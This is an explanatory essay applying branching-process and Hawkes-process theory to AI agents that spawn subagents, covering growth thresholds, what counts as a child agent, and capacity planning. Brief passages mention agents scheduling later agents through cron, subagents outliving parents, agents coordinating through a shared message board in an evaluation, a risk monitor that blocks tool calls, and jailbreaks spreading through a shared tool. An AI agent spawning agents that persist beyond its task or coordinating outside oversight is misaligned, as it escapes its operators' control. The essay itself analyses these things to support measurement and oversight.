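# The branching ratio of AI agents that spawn subagents

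## What is a branching ratio, and why apply it to agents that start other agents?

A branching ratio is the average number of new members that each member of a population produces. The idea comes from branching process theory, a part of probability theory that began with the survival of family names and now also covers nuclear chain reactions and the early spread of epidemics. In all of these settings, every family line eventually dies out if the ratio is below one, while a line has some chance of growing forever if the ratio is above one. AI agents can now form similar lines, because an agent can start other agents to do parts of its task and those agents can sometimes start more, which raises the question of whether the same threshold applies to them.

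### Agents and subagents

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model picks an action, such as reading a file or running a command, the program carries it out, and the model receives the result before picking the next one. A parent agent can start another agent, called a subagent or child agent, to do part of its task. In Claude Code, a coding agent, starting a subagent is one of the actions the model can pick. The parent writes a message summarizing the subtask, and the subagent works from that message and sends back a summary, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*.

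The main reason to delegate work to a subagent is that a model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, is limited. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, warns that test logs, exploration notes and other intermediate output bury useful information and make a long session less reliable. A subagent has its own context window, so this output stays there and only a summary reaches the parent. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) argues that a subagent's main value is what it keeps out of the parent's context, and that speed is a lesser benefit. The argument rests on one incident, and Garg calls the work exploratory.

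Starting a subagent with a fresh context has a drawback. *SearchSwarm* (2026), which presents a system for long research tasks, reports that subagents given only an instruction tend to search aimlessly or recheck what the parent has already confirmed. The system therefore has the parent pass on the state of the investigation along with the task.

Delegation also lets work run in parallel. OpenAI's guide describes a code review with one subagent for security risks, one for missing tests and one for maintainability. It recommends parallel agents mainly for reading and analysis, since several agents editing code at once can interfere with each other. Subagents can also have specialised roles. For example, a user of Claude Code can define a reviewer that may read files but not change them, or send simple jobs to a cheaper model. Each subagent adds to the cost by making its own calls to a model,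 so the number of agents in a run is a rough guide to what the run costs.

### How a delegation tree forms

Suppose a person asks an agent to review a software change. This root agent starts three reviewers. Two finish without starting other agents, while the third finds two possible bugs and starts a verifier for each. The run now has six agents (one root, three children and two grandchildren), which form a delegation tree. The path from the root through the third reviewer to a verifier is a delegation chain, and the verifier is at depth two. An agent's fan-out is the number of children it starts over its lifetime, which is three for the root, two for the third reviewer and zero for the others.

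Such a tree requires subagents that can start their own subagents, which became common in mainstream coding tools only in 2026. In March, the software developer Willison (2026) described subagents as widely supported and listed documentation from several vendors, but these subagents usually could not start others. A user of the code editor Cursor complained in a feature request, *Recursive Subagents, CLI Support, and Flexible Model Selection for Task Tool*, that the hierarchy was only one level deep. Cursor removed that limit in version 2.5, letting subagents start their own and "creating a tree of coordinated work", according to its *Plugins, Sandbox Access Controls, and Async Subagents*. Claude Code added the same ability in June, according to Anthropic's *Week 24 · June 8–12, 2026* (2026).

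Researchers had built such systems a little earlier. *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (2025) presents a tool for analysing firmware, the software built into devices, in which every agent can delegate, including agents started by other agents. The firmware being analysed determines the shape of the tree of agents at run time. Nesting is still not universal. For example, SearchSwarm, from June 2026, does not give its subagents the delegation tool.

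Fan-out also depends on who decides to delegate. A user who asks for three reviewers fixes the root's fan-out in advance. When the model decides, fan-out can differ from one run to the next, so it starts to make sense to describe it with probabilities. In May 2026 Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked. By September OpenAI allowed ChatGPT to delegate unprompted at its highest setting, Ultra, when parallel work would noticeably improve speed or quality.

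Branching processes describe repeated fan-out, which is the worry behind the branching ratio. In the May 2026 version of its Codex setup guide, OpenAI advised most users against deeper nesting because it "can turn broad delegation instructions into repeated fan-out" and so raise token use, delay and the load on the user's machine.

### The Galton-Watson process

*On the Probability of the Extinction of Families*, published by Watson and Galton in 1874, introduced the basic model to study the disappearance of once-prominent families. In the model, each man has some probability of having no adult sons, one adult son, two, and so on. To make the problem tractable, they held these probabilities fixed from generation to generation. They admitted that nobody could assert this was correct, but they expected real changes to be slow.

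In its modern form, the Galton-Watson process starts with a single individual, generation 0. Each individual's number of children is drawn independently from the same offspring distribution, which assigns probability a₀ to no children, a₁ to one child, a₂ to two, and so on. In *Branching Processes*, Roch draws the result as a tree with a point for each individual and a line between each parent and child. When the process is applied to delegating agents, each individual is an agent, the starting individual is the root agent, and generation k consists of all agents at depth k.

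The mean of the offspring distribution is the branching ratio:

m = a₁ + 2a₂ + 3a₃ + …

Each agent has m children on average, so the expected number of agents is m in generation 1, m² in generation 2 and mᵏ in generation k. Probabilists call the process subcritical if m is below one, critical if m equals one and supercritical if m is above one. In the subcritical case the expected generation sizes shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, and that sum is the expected size of the whole tree, root included:

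1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

The same shrinkage means the tree must end. Durham University's lecture notes on probability point out that the chance of generation k having any members is at most mᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows. With m = 0.6, fewer than one tree in a hundred reaches generation ten.

Above the threshold, averages no longer settle what happens to a particular tree. The useful quantity there is the extinction probability q, the chance that the tree at some point stops growing. To find it one needs the generating function of the offspring distribution:

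f(s) = a₀ + a₁s + a₂s² + a₃s³ + …

If each child independently has some property with probability s, then f(s) is the probability that all of an agent's children have it, allowing for any number of children. An agent with no children counts as meeting this condition.

Now let the property be that the child's own branch of the tree dies out. Each child begins a branch under the same conditions as the root, so this happens with probability q. The whole tree dies out exactly when all of the root's branches do. Hence

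q = f(q)

q = 1 always solves this equation, because the probabilities add up to one, but there may be a smaller solution. The extinction probability is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. This is because f(0) is the chance that generation 1 is empty, f(f(0)) is the chance that generation 2 is empty, and so on, and these chances never decrease and converge to the smallest solution.

The threshold is at one because the curve of f bends upwards and has slope m at s = 1. If m is greater than one, the curve must cross the diagonal somewhere below s = 1, so q is less than one. If m is one or less, the curve does not cross the diagonal below s = 1, and extinction is certain. This holds as long as an agent has some chance of starting no children. If every agent starts exactly one child, m equals one and the chain never ends.

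### An example with three children

Suppose each agent, including every child, splits its task among three children with probability p and otherwise works alone. The branching ratio is then m = 3p, which reaches the threshold of 1 at p = 1/3.

At p = 0.2, the branching ratio is 0.6 and the expected tree size is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 agents, but the distribution of sizes is skewed. In 80% of runs, the root works alone. No tree has two or three agents, about 10% have exactly four, and nearly 4% have more than ten.

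At p = 0.4, the branching ratio is 1.2. The extinction probability is the smallest solution of q = 0.6 + 0.4q³ between 0 and 1, which is (√7 − 1)/2, or about 0.823. So about 82% of trees die out, most of them immediately, because the root has a 60% chance of never delegating. Yet the expected size of generation k is 1.2ᵏ, which is about 6 at generation ten and 38 at generation twenty, and grows without limit. All of that growth comes from a minority of trees. About 19% still have agents in generation ten, and those trees average about 32 agents in that generation.

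| p | Branching ratio m | Expected agents in generation 10 | Extinction probability q | Expected tree size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.006 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 | 10 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 0.823 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 58 | 0.618 | infinite |

The average tree size rises steeply well before the threshold. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.3 only modestly changes how readily an agent delegates, but it makes the average tree four times as large.

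Someone who looked only at runs that ended by themselves would mistake a supercritical process for a subcritical one. The trees that die out follow their own branching law, which f and q determine. At p = 0.4, an agent in such a tree has three children with a probability of only about 0.27, so the branching ratio among these trees is 0.81. Their average size is about 5.3 agents.

### What "growing without bound" can mean

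People who worry that agents might multiply without limit may have in mind a long chain, a large tree, or a rising expected size, which don't always occur together.

The depth of a tree of agents does not determine how many agents it contains. If each agent hands its remaining work to a single successor, the chain can reach depth fifty with only fifty-one agents, perhaps only one of them busy at any moment. If a root agent instead starts 500 children and none of them delegates, the tree has 501 agents but stops growing at depth one. Large trees also occasionally arise by chance when the branching ratio m is below one.

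Expected size is an average over many runs, so even when it rises, it is a poor guide to a typical run. In the critical case, p = 1/3, extinction is certain and the expected size of every generation is exactly one, but the expected size of the whole tree is infinite. Only about one tree in a hundred is still alive at generation 100, but those that are have about a hundred agents in that generation, which keeps the average at one.

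In the branching model, a single tree can grow forever only if the ratio is above the threshold, and even then it may die out. Real trees always end, if only because money or computing capacity runs out. With a supercritical ratio, an operator would see the tree keep growing in some share of runs until something outside the branching model stopped it.

### Why the threshold appeals

If the model holds, the average number of children each agent starts determines how the whole tree behaves. An operator could estimate this average from small trees and learn something about large ones before paying to run them. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) applies a branching process to trees of language-model agents. It uses the same formula for expected size below the threshold, but counts only the children that receive authority to take risky actions. Its numerical results come from synthetic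 studies, so they do not show the branching ratio of agents in actual use.

The Hawkes process is a related model that includes time. It describes events, such as earthquakes and their aftershocks, that each temporarily raise the rate of further events. Its branching ratio, n, is the average number of events that one event directly triggers. Here too, one is the threshold between bursts that fade and activity that can keep building. Agent starts have timestamps and can lead to further starts, so an analyst might hope to estimate n from start times alone, even when a log does not record which agent started which.

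## What counts as a child agent?

The branching ratio is an average number of children, so its value depends on what an analyst counts as a child. An agent can start a fresh agent, copy itself, replace a failed helper, send more work to an existing one, or write a script that calls a model many times. All of these pass work on, but only some create a new agent. Vendors' definitions leave the borderline cases open. OpenAI, for example, defines a subagent as "a delegated agent that Codex starts to handle a specific task". This definition leaves unclear whether a restarted agent counts as a second subagent, and what counts as the parent when a script starts subagents.

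### One session under three rules

Suppose a root agent splits a task among four helpers. Two fail, and the root starts a replacement for each. One helper writes a script that makes 30 separate model calls, each of which only labels one document.

Counting by subtask gives four children, because a replacement takes over the same piece of work. Counting by agent gives six, because each replacement is a new agent. Counting by context adds a child each time a model is started on a fresh context, so the helper with the script has 30 children, in addition to the root's six.

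| Counting rule | Members of the tree, root included | Children | Children per member | Root's fan-out | Children per helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By subtask | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 4 | 0 |
| By agent | 7 | 6 | 0.86 | 6 | 0 |
| By context | 37 | 36 | 0.97 | 6 | 5 |

The rules differ most on the helpers. Counting by context gives them an average of five children each, which looks far above the threshold. But none of these 30 calls can start anything, so the tree can't grow any further.

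The figures for children per member are closer together only because every member of a finished tree except the root is a child. A tree with N members therefore has (N − 1)/N children per member under any counting rule, which is always below one. Putting this ratio into the formula for expected tree size, 1/(1 − m), gives N again. One finished session therefore can't establish whether the agents' branching ratio is above or below the threshold of one.

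An estimate has to pool many sessions, which makes the choice of counting rule matter a lot. Suppose the root works alone in 90 sessions out of 100, and the other ten look like the session above. Counting by subtask gives 40 children among 140 members, a ratio of 0.29. Counting by agent gives 60 among 160, or 0.38, and counting by context gives 360 among 460, or 0.78. For the same agent behavior, the average tree has 1.4, 1.6 or 4.6 members, depending on the rule.

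Mixing the rules is worse. An analyst who counts the 30 calls as children in the original session but divides by its seven agents gets about 5.1 children per agent.

### A test for growth

A count of children can be used for the growth threshold if each child is able to have children of its own and has exactly one parent.

Whether a helper can delegate matters because the Galton-Watson process gives every child the same offspring distribution as its parent. A helper that can never delegate makes the tree larger but can't keep it going. Suppose each agent that can delegate starts ten helpers, of which only 0.9 on average can also delegate. The ratio to compare with the threshold is then 0.9 rather than 10, so the number of agents able to delegate shrinks by an average of a tenth each generation, and the tree dies out.

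The agents form a tree only if each child has one parent. If two agents both count as the parent of one helper, that helper is included in both of their fan-outs, and the fan-outs add up to more children than exist.

The firmware-analysis system in *LLMs as Firmware Experts* meets both conditions, because every agent in its tree can delegate and every agent except the root has one parent.

Depth caps complicate the test. By default, Claude Code allows three layers of subagents below the root, and according to Anthropic an ordinary subagent in the lowest layer does not get the tool for starting agents. If such an agent did not count as a child, tightening the cap would change the definition of a child as well as the number of children. It makes more sense to count it as a child if the same kind of agent could delegate higher up in the tree.

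### Fresh agents, forks and specialists

The clearest case of a child is a new agent that has its own context window and can delegate, but even this takes several forms. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that five of them can start subagents, each through a different mechanism:

- Codex CLI gives the model separate tools for starting an agent, sending it input, resuming it, waiting for it and closing it.
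- OpenCode has one tool, with which the model picks a specialist from a set of roles. The software fixes what each role may do.
- OpenHands creates a second controller for the child and records the delegation in the parent's event history.
- Cline has one tool for a new task and another for using subagents.
- Gemini CLI runs the subagent in a separate loop with its own turn limit and deadline.

In Codex CLI, only the tool that starts a subagent creates a child, so counting every call to a delegation tool would wrongly include messages and waits. A sixth system, Prometheus, nests one fixed workflow inside another, at least four levels deep, which Rombaut treats as implicit delegation. The programmers decided the nesting in advance, so the tree can't grow beyond what they wrote.

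A fork in Claude Code is a subagent that starts with its parent's whole conversation instead of a short task message. It works separately from its parent, so it is a new agent with one parent. It can't start further forks, but if it hasn't reached the depth limit, it can start ordinary subagents, which is enough to pass the test. Forks and ordinary subagents have different options, so their average fan-out may differ, and it helps to record them separately.

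Fixed specialists are harder to classify, because the word "agent" covers very different things. AutoCodeRover, another system in Rombaut's survey, has a "proxy agent" that turns the main agent's plain-language choice of tools into structured data. A run can have up to 15 search rounds, so the proxy can add 15 model calls, or more if some need repeating. Codex CLI has a "Guardian" subagent that rates the risk of each tool call from 0 to 100, and the program blocks calls that score above 80. Both process another agent's next step without taking on any part of the task. If they counted as children, an agent's fan-out would rise with every tool call it made, even if it never delegated.

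Other specialists are full agents with fewer tools. For example, a user of Claude Code can define a reviewer agent that lacks the tool for starting other agents. The reviewer does delegated work and costs money. But its fan-out is zero anywhere in the tree, so it fails the test for growth.

### Replacements, renewals and follow-up messages

*Quine* (Ke, 2026) distinguishes an agent that starts a child from one that starts over. It runs each agent as an ordinary operating-system process and uses the process number as the agent's identity. The fork operation (Ke uses the word for starting any child) creates a process with a new number and a new mission. The exec operation doesn't create a child, because it clears the agent's context but keeps its number, its parent and, by default, its mission.

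Ke's test runs show both forking and renewal. An agent with eight turns to search 1,000 files forked ten workers, some of which forked 25 more between them, making 36 sessions on three levels. In a different task, an agent that had to read 178,000 tokens renewed itself nine times, saving its progress each time. An analyst who counts by identity would see one agent with no children, while one who counts by context would see a chain of ten agents, each with one child except the last.

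Retries after a failure can produce more agent runs than there are subtasks. In Claude Code, an agent can write a script, called a dynamic workflow, that runs many subagents. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, if one of these subagents stops producing output for long enough, the software restarts it from the same prompt, up to five times, so one subtask can take six attempts. Each new attempt has no record of the previous one's work, but any files the previous one changed stay changed. Relaunching a stopped workflow can add more runs. If agents A, B, C and D started in that order and B failed, Claude Code reuses A's saved result and runs the other three again, which makes seven runs for four subtasks.

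When measuring growth, each attempt at a task should count as a separate child if the agent making it can delegate. A failed agent may already have started children of its own, and merging the attempts would give one child the combined offspring of up to six agents. The parent is the agent that asked for the work, even if the software restarts it after a failure.

Many retries, however, create no new agent. The firmware system repeats a failed model query up to three times within the same agent. Claude Code prompts a subagent to continue if its response breaks off partway, and can switch it to a backup model if the original is unavailable. A subagent that switches models still counts as the same child.

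SWE-agent, which Rombaut's survey also covers, can make several complete attempts at a task and have a reviewer model choose the best. The surrounding program starts these attempts, so they have no parent agent and are better treated as separate root agents than as siblings.

A follow-up message to an existing child does not create a child either. In Claude Code, a message to a finished subagent resumes it under the same ID, with its full history. Anthropic notes that the subagent then appears as running again in the task list, so an analyst who counts run starts will count it twice. Counting names can instead miss children, because a new agent can take over the name of an old one.

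An agent's parent should be the agent that started it, not the one that receives its result, because only the recipient can change during the agent's life. In an interactive session, a subagent can resume an agent that it didn't start, and the resumed agent then reports to that subagent. In some settings, a subagent can also outlast its parent, and its result then goes to the root.

### Scripts, shell commands and schedules

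A script is not an agent, but it can start agents or call a model directly. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes scripts that run tens to hundreds of parallel subagents in one session. Teknium's *Dynamic Workflow* gives instructions for the same approach in Hermes, another agent system.

Suppose a root agent writes a script that starts 200 subagents. If the script counts as a member of the tree, the root has one child and the script has 200. Otherwise, the root has 200 children. Leaving the script out is better for measuring growth, because every member of the tree is then an agent and the root's children include the subagents it started through the script.

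The root may not know how many children it will have when it writes the script. In an example from Anthropic's workflow guide, the script starts one agent to list the files in a folder and then starts an auditor for each file. A folder with 200 files gives the root 201 children. The agent that listed the files determined the number of auditors, but it isn't their parent because it didn't start them.

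Scripts that only call a model are different because those calls cost money but can't spawn subagents. Agentless, one of the systems Rombaut examined, generates 20 candidate fixes for a bug by default, each in a single call. Prometheus makes up to ten calls to vote on which fix to submit. The 30 calls in the session above can't spawn subagents either.

An agent with command-line access can also start another agent like any other program. Ke points out that a Quine agent can do this with the `quine` command, but describes it as a side effect of the design, not a second way to delegate. The new agent still counts as a child when measuring growth, because it can have children of its own and a specific agent started it. An analyst who looks only at the delegation tool will miss it.

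The same test works for an agent that starts later. Quine works with cron, the standard Unix scheduler, so an agent could in principle schedule another to start the next morning, and the new agent would be its child. A recurring job is awkward to count because its creator's fan-out keeps rising until someone cancels the job. A daily job has produced 30 children after 30 days, even if its creator finished on the first day. An agent that only schedules its own continuation doesn't create a child. By default, ordinary subagents in Claude Code have no scheduling tools, though members of agent teams keep some of them.

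### Recruiting agents that already exist

Agents can also pass work to agents they didn't start. Anthropic describes Claude Code's agent teams as groups of sessions with a lead, a shared task list and a way to message one another. When a member takes a task from the list, the number of agents stays the same, so there is no new child. The firmware system has a shared agent that stores findings for the whole tree. Many agents call it, but none creates it for its own task. If each call made it a child, it would have as many parents as callers.

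Recruitment can happen without any such design. In August 2026, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation coordinated through a shared message board (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

An agent can recruit other agents that are already running, which can make the group much more active without giving the recruiter any children. Suppose an agent posts a request, and five running agents respond by starting two helpers each. The requesting agent has no children and the five have two each, even though none of the ten helpers would exist without the request. Several messages may also jointly persuade an agent to act, in which case no single sender is responsible.

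### Which rule to use

| Candidate | Able to have children? | Exactly one parent? | Child for growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agent with its own context | Yes, if it has the tool | Yes | Yes, if it can delegate |
| Forked copy of the parent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed specialist | Often not | Yes | Only if it can delegate |
| Replacement after a failure | Yes, if the original could | Yes, the agent that asked for the work | Yes, if it can delegate |
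| Follow-up message to a child | No new agent | No new agent | No |
| Subtask for an existing agent | No new agent | No new agent | No |
| Single model call from a script | No | Yes | No |
| Agent started through a script or shell | Yes, if it has the tool | Yes, the agent that ran the script or command | Yes, if it can delegate |
| Agent scheduled to run later | Yes, if it has the tool | Yes, if records show who scheduled it | Yes, if it can delegate |

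The best rule for measuring growth, then, is to count by agent and leave out those that can never delegate. In the session above, the root has six children if its helpers can start agents and none if they can't, because the tree could not then have grown past them.

Counting by context is more useful for estimating cost because it includes failed attempts and the 30 calls, but the estimate is still rough. A fork's first request reuses stored work from its parent's conversation, so it costs less than a fresh subagent's first request with the same background. Counting by subtask leaves out most of the cost, but it is good for comparing how different models divide up a task because failures don't affect it.

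For accountability, the parent is a starting point, but other agents may have given the child instructions later. A record should therefore include follow-up messages, recruitment and who wrote each script, as well as which agent started which. It should also separate an agent's instructions from the user's. Claude Code does this when its automatic permission check reviews a workflow subagent's actions, by not counting the script's prompt as a request from the user. None of these counts shows which agents had permission to act at all.

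## Does the Hawkes threshold carry over to delegation?

The Hawkes threshold of one carries over to delegating agents that fit the branching model. It comes from the Galton-Watson process that a Hawkes process contains, so it applies however quickly or slowly agents start their children. Much of the Hawkes timing model does not carry over, because it assumes a particular pattern of starts over time. Agents break that pattern when they start children in batches, wait for one another or cancel one another.

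### How a Hawkes process works

Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, define a Hawkes process by its intensity λ(t), the expected number of events per unit of time at time t, given everything that happened earlier:

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

The background rate μ covers events that no earlier event triggered. The sum runs over all earlier events, at times t₁, t₂ and so on. Each adds an amount φ that depends only on how long ago it happened. The function φ, called the kernel, is never negative.

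Adding up one event's contributions over all later times gives the branching ratio:

n = ∫ φ(t) dt, taken from t = 0 to infinity

A common choice is the exponential kernel φ(t) = αe^(−βt), for which n = α/β. With α = 3 and β = 5 per hour, n is 0.6 and each event at first adds three events per hour to the rate. This effect fades over time, and the events it directly triggers occur after an average of 12 minutes.

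If n is below one, the process has a finite long-run rate R. The background supplies μ events per hour, and each event triggers n more, so R = μ + nR, which gives

R = μ/(1 − n)

With ten outside arrivals an hour, the long-run rate is 25 events an hour at n = 0.6 and 100 at n = 0.9. At n = 1 the equation has no solution. Steady outside arrivals then rule out a finite average rate, as Gao, Wang and Zhu (2026) note in *Hydrodynamic and Stochastic Limits of Space-Time Hawkes Processes*.

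### The family tree inside the process

Hawkes and Oakes showed in 1974 that the same process can be built from families. Cui, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Renewal Hawkes Processes*, set out the construction:

1. Outside arrivals, called immigrants, occur at random at rate μ, independently of one another.
2. Each immigrant has a Poisson number of children with mean n, so it has k children with probability e^(−n)nᵏ/k!.
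3. Each child arrives after a delay, drawn independently from the density φ(t)/n.
4. Each child has children of its own in the same way.

The Hawkes process consists of the immigrants and all their descendants. According to *Exact and Asymptotic Analysis of General Multivariate Hawkes Processes* (2021), the original proof compared these families to a population in which birth rates depend on age, newcomers keep arriving and nobody dies.

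Within a family, only the delays in step 3 involve time. Without them, each immigrant is the root of an ordinary Galton-Watson process with Poisson offspring. *Hawkes Processes* (2015) describes the construction as "a Galton–Watson process with a modified time dimension". *Large deviations of Poisson cluster processes* (2007) gives the expected size of a family as 1/(1 − n), which is the formula for expected tree size in branching theory.

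Longer delays stretch the kernel but leave its total unchanged, so they slow growth without moving the threshold. With an exponential kernel, the expected rate of a family's events grows in proportion to e^(β(n−1)t). At n = 1.2, it doubles about every 17 minutes with an average delay of five minutes, and about every three and a half hours with an average delay of an hour. Below the threshold, the same formula gives the speed of decline. With an average delay of five minutes, the expected activity from one arrival halves about every 9 minutes at n = 0.6 and every 35 minutes at n = 0.9.

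### Requests, agents and delays

| Hawkes process | Delegation |
|---|---|
| Outside arrival | A user request, which starts a root agent |
| Event | The start of an agent |
| Background rate μ | Requests per hour |
| Kernel φ | The rate at which a parent starts children, by time since its own start |
| Branching ratio n | Average number of children per agent, m |
| Family | Delegation tree |
| Long-run rate μ/(1 − n) | Agent starts per hour, roots included |

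If users send ten requests an hour and each agent spawns 0.6 subagents on average, the system starts 25 agents an hour. If each runs for 12 minutes, five are running on average. *Exact and Asymptotic Analysis of General Multivariate Hawkes Processes* adds departures to the family construction, which lets researchers study the number still present as well as the number of arrivals.

Real requests follow working hours, so the background rate μ is unlikely to be constant. This matters little for the threshold, because the rate at which root agents arrive does not affect how many children each agent has. Laub and colleagues note that researchers often replace the constant with a rate that varies over time.

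The kernel also shows that a high ratio doesn't always mean fast growth. Suppose every agent has a 1% chance of setting up a daily job that starts one new agent a day, and nobody ever cancels these jobs. The expected number of children per agent is then infinite, but the expected total number of agents would take about 70 days to double.

### Batches keep the average but change the spread

Agents often start several children together. For example, Hermes runs up to three children at once by default, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents. The basic Hawkes process does not allow two events at the same moment. Recording the starts a few milliseconds apart would not solve the problem, because in a Hawkes process one child's start does not change the probability that its parent will start another. When an agent starts a batch, the first child's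 start makes another almost certain.

Batches leave the threshold and the average tree size as they were, because both depend only on the mean number of children. They do change the chance that a tree dies out. The three rules below all give a branching ratio of 1.2:

| How an agent delegates | Chance it works alone | Chance the tree dies out |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson number of children, mean 1.2 | 30% | 69% |
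| Three children with probability 0.4 | 60% | 82% |
| Twenty children with probability 0.06 | 94% | 98% |

All three rules are supercritical, with an expected size of 1.2ᵏ for generation k. But growth lasts in nearly a third of trees under the Poisson rule and in only one in fifty under the last rule.

Below the threshold, starting subagents in batches makes tree sizes vary more. The variance of tree size is σ²/(1 − m)³, where m is the branching ratio and σ² is the variance of the number of children per agent. At a ratio of 0.6, the average tree has 2.5 agents whether or not children start in batches. The standard deviation is 3.1 agents if the number of children follows a Poisson distribution, 4.7 if agents start children in threes, and 13.5 if they start them in twenties. An operator who used the Poisson figure to plan capacity would run short much more often than expected.

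Seismologists partly address this problem by giving each earthquake in their models a magnitude and letting larger earthquakes trigger more aftershocks on average. An analyst could likewise give each agent a task size and let agents with larger tasks start more children. This makes fan-out vary more, but each agent's children still start independently of each other, so the model does not reproduce batches. It also needs a different calculation if children systematically get smaller tasks than their parents.

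### Waiting, cancelling and caps

The kernel in the basic Hawkes process is never negative, so an event can't make later events less likely. In delegation, some events can reduce the chance of further spawning. Ke describes how a parent in Quine can pause until its child finishes, which temporarily stops the parent from starting other children. Rombaut lists a Codex CLI tool that closes a child, which can prevent grandchildren if the parent uses it early.

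Waiting to start children leaves the branching ratio unchanged, while cancelling them can lower it. A parent that starts three children one at a time, waiting for each to finish, still has three children, although their start times no longer follow a Poisson pattern. If a parent cancels a child that would otherwise have delegated, the average number of children per agent falls. An analyst should therefore count the children that agents start, rather than those they plan.

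The basic process also adds the effects of separate events, so ten running agents raise the rate of new starts ten times as much as one agent of the same age. This fails if the agents share a budget or compete for a limited number of places.

Brémaud and Massoulié (1996), in *Stability of Nonlinear Hawkes Processes*, allow for both inhibition and effects that do not add up. In their version, the rate is

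λ(t) = g(Σ h(t − tᵢ))

Here h can be negative, so an event can hold back later ones, and g converts the combined influence into a rate that is never negative. Choosing g(x) = μ + x and h = φ gives back the ordinary Hawkes process. Suppose that changing the input of g by one unit never changes the rate by more than L units. The process is then stable if

L ∫ |h(t)| dt < 1

A process is stable if it settles into a unique steady pattern with a finite average rate. For the ordinary process, L is 1, so the condition becomes n < 1.

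The condition is sufficient but not necessary for stability, and the absolute value makes it conservative. Suppose L is one and the positive part of h adds up to 0.8 while the negative part adds up to 0.5. The net influence is only 0.3, but the left-hand side of the condition is 1.3, which exceeds one, so the condition can't establish stability. The 1.3 is also not an average number of children, so the left-hand side is no longer a branching ratio, only a limit on how strongly one event can influence later ones. Brémaud and Massoulié point out that the earlier branching arguments are not available for this general process, so they had to prove stability by other means.

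They also prove that a process with a maximum rate is stable for any finite integral of |h|, provided that g is not too steep and the influence of old events fades fast enough. One of their examples of a nonlinear process is a service with K servers and no waiting room, which turns away new arrivals while all K are busy. A system-wide limit on running agents would work similarly if the software refused to start more at the limit.

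Limiting how many children each parent may run at once does not cap the rate at which the whole system starts agents. If the limit is three and children may delegate too, each new agent adds room for three more. Even a system-wide limit guarantees only a steady pattern of activity, possibly at a high rate. With a limit of 20 agents at once, each running for ten minutes, the system could keep starting 120 agents an hour for a very long time.

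### Planners and workers

A single average can mislead when agents have different roles. In Hermes, ordinary children can't start their own subagents by default, but a user can configure an orchestrator role that allows deeper trees. The Hawkes process handles such differences by giving each type of event its own rate and each pair of types its own kernel. Each kernel's total is the expected number of children of one type per parent of another type.

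Suppose a system has planners, which mostly divide up work, and workers, which mostly carry it out:

| Parent | Planners it starts, on average | Workers it starts, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.5 | 4 |
| Worker | 0.2 | 0 |

These four numbers form a matrix, and the threshold now applies to its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. After the first few generations, the expected size of each generation is about the spectral radius times that of the one before. Laub and colleagues state that an ordinary Hawkes process is stable exactly when the spectral radius is below one. Brémaud and Massoulié prove that a similar condition is sufficient for nonlinear Hawkes processes to be stable. As with one type, the threshold comes from the family tree and requires no assumption about delays.

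For this matrix, the eigenvalues solve

x² − 0.5x − 0.8 = 0

The larger solution, which is the spectral radius, is about 1.18, so the system is supercritical. Delegation from workers to planners is the rarest kind, but reducing it is enough to make the system subcritical. If a worker starts only 0.1 planners on average, the last term becomes 0.4 and the radius falls to about 0.93.

Counting only planners shows why. Each planner leads to 0.5 new planners directly and to more through its four workers. With 0.2 planners per worker, the total is 0.5 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.3 new planners per planner. With 0.1, the total is 0.9. It reaches one at 0.125 planners per worker, or one planner for every eight workers. The total of 1.3 is larger than the spectral radius of 1.18 because the route through a worker takes two generations, but both are above one in the same cases.

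The first few generations would not reveal which system is which. Starting from one planner, the expected numbers of agents are:

| Generation | 0.1 planners per worker | 0.2 planners per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 14.4 |

Both systems start with 4.5 children and shrink in the second generation. An analyst would conclude that both grow if they measured only the root's fan-out, or that both die out if they compared the first two generations.

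Although the system is subcritical, it can still produce large trees. A tree that starts with a planner contains 10 planners and 40 workers on average, while one that starts with a worker contains six agents in total on average. If workers could never start planners, the spectral radius would be 0.5, the planners' own branching ratio.

Averaging the two roles' fan-outs equally gives about 2.3 in both systems. The average should instead be weighted by each role's share of agents once the mix has settled. In the supercritical system, about 23% of agents in later generations are planners, which have 4.5 children each on average, and the rest are workers, which have 0.2. The weighted average is 1.18, the same as the spectral radius.

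### Hawkes models of agent errors and harm

Three papers from 2026 apply Hawkes processes to AI agents, but none models agents starting subagents. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, come closest in form. They model a fleet of agents in which a harmful event at one agent can trigger harmful events at others, for example when a successful jailbreak spreads through a shared tool. Each entry in their matrix is the expected number of harmful events that one harmful event at a given agent directly triggers at another.

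The fleet is provably stable only if the spectral radius is below one. In the simplest case, every agent affects every other equally, and an event triggers η further events on average across the fleet. The spectral radius is then η, and each agent's long-run rate of harmful events is its background rate divided by 1 − η. Splitting the fleet into equal, isolated groups divides the radius by the number of groups, so a fleet with η = 1.5 would become stable if an operator split it into two such groups, each with a radius of 0.75.

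This result does not carry over to delegation. Isolation halves the number of further events because an exploit that can't cross between groups loses its targets on the other side, but a planner that can't start helpers in another group can usually start just as many in its own. The number of agents in the fleet is also fixed, and the "offspring" are events that happen to those agents, so a fleet could be supercritical in this sense without any agent starting another.

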